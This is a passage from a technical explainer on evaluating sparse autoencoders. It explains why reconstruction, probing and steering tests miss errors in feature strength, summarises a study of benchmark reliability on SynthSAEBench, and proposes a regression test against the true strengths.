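In three settings, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed the output test. None passed when Li shuffled the encoders of a copied SAE but kept its atoms, even though every matched pair of atoms had a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

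### Reconstruction, probing and interventions

Reconstruction error depends only on the contributions, and squaring makes small errors in them hard to notice. If all strengths are 10% too low, the squared error is 1% of the activation's squared length, whereas reversing every contribution would make it 400%. An error in a single feature is even harder to notice: if the feature accounts for one fortieth of the squared length and is perpendicular to the others, halving its strength adds only 0.6%. A low error also doesn't establish that the atoms are right, as the 45-degree dictionary showed.

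The ratio of the reconstruction's length to the activation's length is less informative. Suppose two perpendicular atoms of length 1 have true strengths of 3 and 4, so the activation has length 5. Reconstructions with strengths of 4 and 3, or of −3 and 4, also have length 5, so the ratio is 1 in both cases, although the squared reconstruction errors are 2 and 36.

Probing tests train a classifier on a few features, and training can compensate for errors of scale or sign. If a feature's strengths are half as large as they should be, training can double its weight, and if they have the wrong sign, training can reverse the sign of its weight. A penalty on large weights makes the result depend somewhat on scale, because features with small strengths need larger weights. The F1 score in SynthSAEBench depends only on whether a feature is active, so multiplying the feature's strengths by 10 doesn't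 change the score.

Whether an intervention can reveal an error depends on what the researcher changes. Subtracting a contribution that is 20% too small leaves 20% of the true contribution in the activation. But when Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M, they added the atom multiplied by 5 and didn't use the encoder's strengths. This test can show that an atom points the wrong way, but not that the SAE reports the wrong amount of it.

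In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether common benchmark scores track SAE quality when the true atoms are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of three benchmark tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark score and the MCC with the true atoms. Probing used 1, 4 or 16 features, and the other two tasks zeroed 10, 100 or 500 features.

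| Task | Fewest features | Middle setting | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a true feature by probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Removing a spurious cue from a classifier | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| Disrupting one classifier without affecting others | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Probing tracks the MCC fairly well but barely separates good SAEs. With 16 features, accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The other two tasks did worse. On the spurious-cue task with 10 features zeroed, a perfect SAE, built from the true atoms and strengths, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the scores for both tasks fell during training with 500 features zeroed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

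This weakens some of the evidence for signed features, because AbsTopK outperformed TopK by the most on these two tasks. Nelson and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the spurious-cue task, and an unreliable benchmark could plausibly explain the conflict.

The study measures true quality with the MCC and the F1 score, so its results don't show whether any benchmark detects errors of scale. An SAE with perfect atoms and the right features active on every input, but with all their strengths halved, would score 1 on both measures.

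### A regression on the true strengths

A direct test would compare the recovered strengths with the true ones, feature by feature. SynthSAEBench generates the true strengths along with the activations, so an analyst could run such a test on it:

1. Match each learned atom to a true atom.
2. Scale the learned atom to the true atom's length, and flip it if their cosine is negative. Adjust its strengths to compensate.
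3. On the inputs that contain the feature, fit a straight line that predicts the recovered strength from the true one.
4. Report the slope, including its sign, and the intercept. Separately, report how often the SAE misses the feature and how strongly it activates when the feature is absent.

Step 2 removes harmless differences of convention, so if the slope still differs from 1 or the intercept from 0, the error is real. The table shows the results the test would give for a feature with true strengths of 2, 4 and 8.

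| What the SAE returns | Absolute cosine of atoms | Correlation of strengths | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct strengths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each strength minus 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Each strength minus 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The right sizes with the wrong sign | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 4 and 8, because of a threshold at 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.29 | −2 |
| Always 0, because the atom points the opposite way | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

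The MCC would be perfect in every row. With the threshold at 3, fitting only the inputs on which the feature is active gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Fitting all the inputs gives a slope of 1.29, which makes the SAE seem to exaggerate differences, so the analyst should report missed inputs separately.

Including the inputs that lack the feature would also mislead. If the feature is present on 1% of inputs and each strength loses 0.1, a line fitted to all the data has a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of almost 0. The constant loss looks like a proportional one because the many zeros pull the line towards the origin.

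The direction of the regression matters too. Suppose the true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is typical of SynthSAEBench, and overlap with other features adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Predicting the recovered strengths from the true ones gives the correct slope of 1 on average, but predicting the true strengths from the recovered ones gives 0.2, even though the SAE has no systematic error.

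With errors of this size, distinguishing a slope of 0.9 from 1 requires about 1,600 inputs that contain the feature. If the feature is active on 0.2% of inputs, the benchmark's software has to generate about 800,000 activations, which takes only seconds.

When the returned strength is regressed on one feature's true strength, a leak from another feature can still look like an error of scale. If the read direction for (1, 0) is (1, 0) instead of (1, −1), the returned strength is the sum of the true strengths of (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the second tends to be half the first whenever both are present, the slope for the first feature is about 1.5. Adding the second feature's true strength to the regression gives a coefficient of 1 for each, which reveals the leak. With 16,384 features, the analyst could include only those that overlap most with the feature or most often occur with it.
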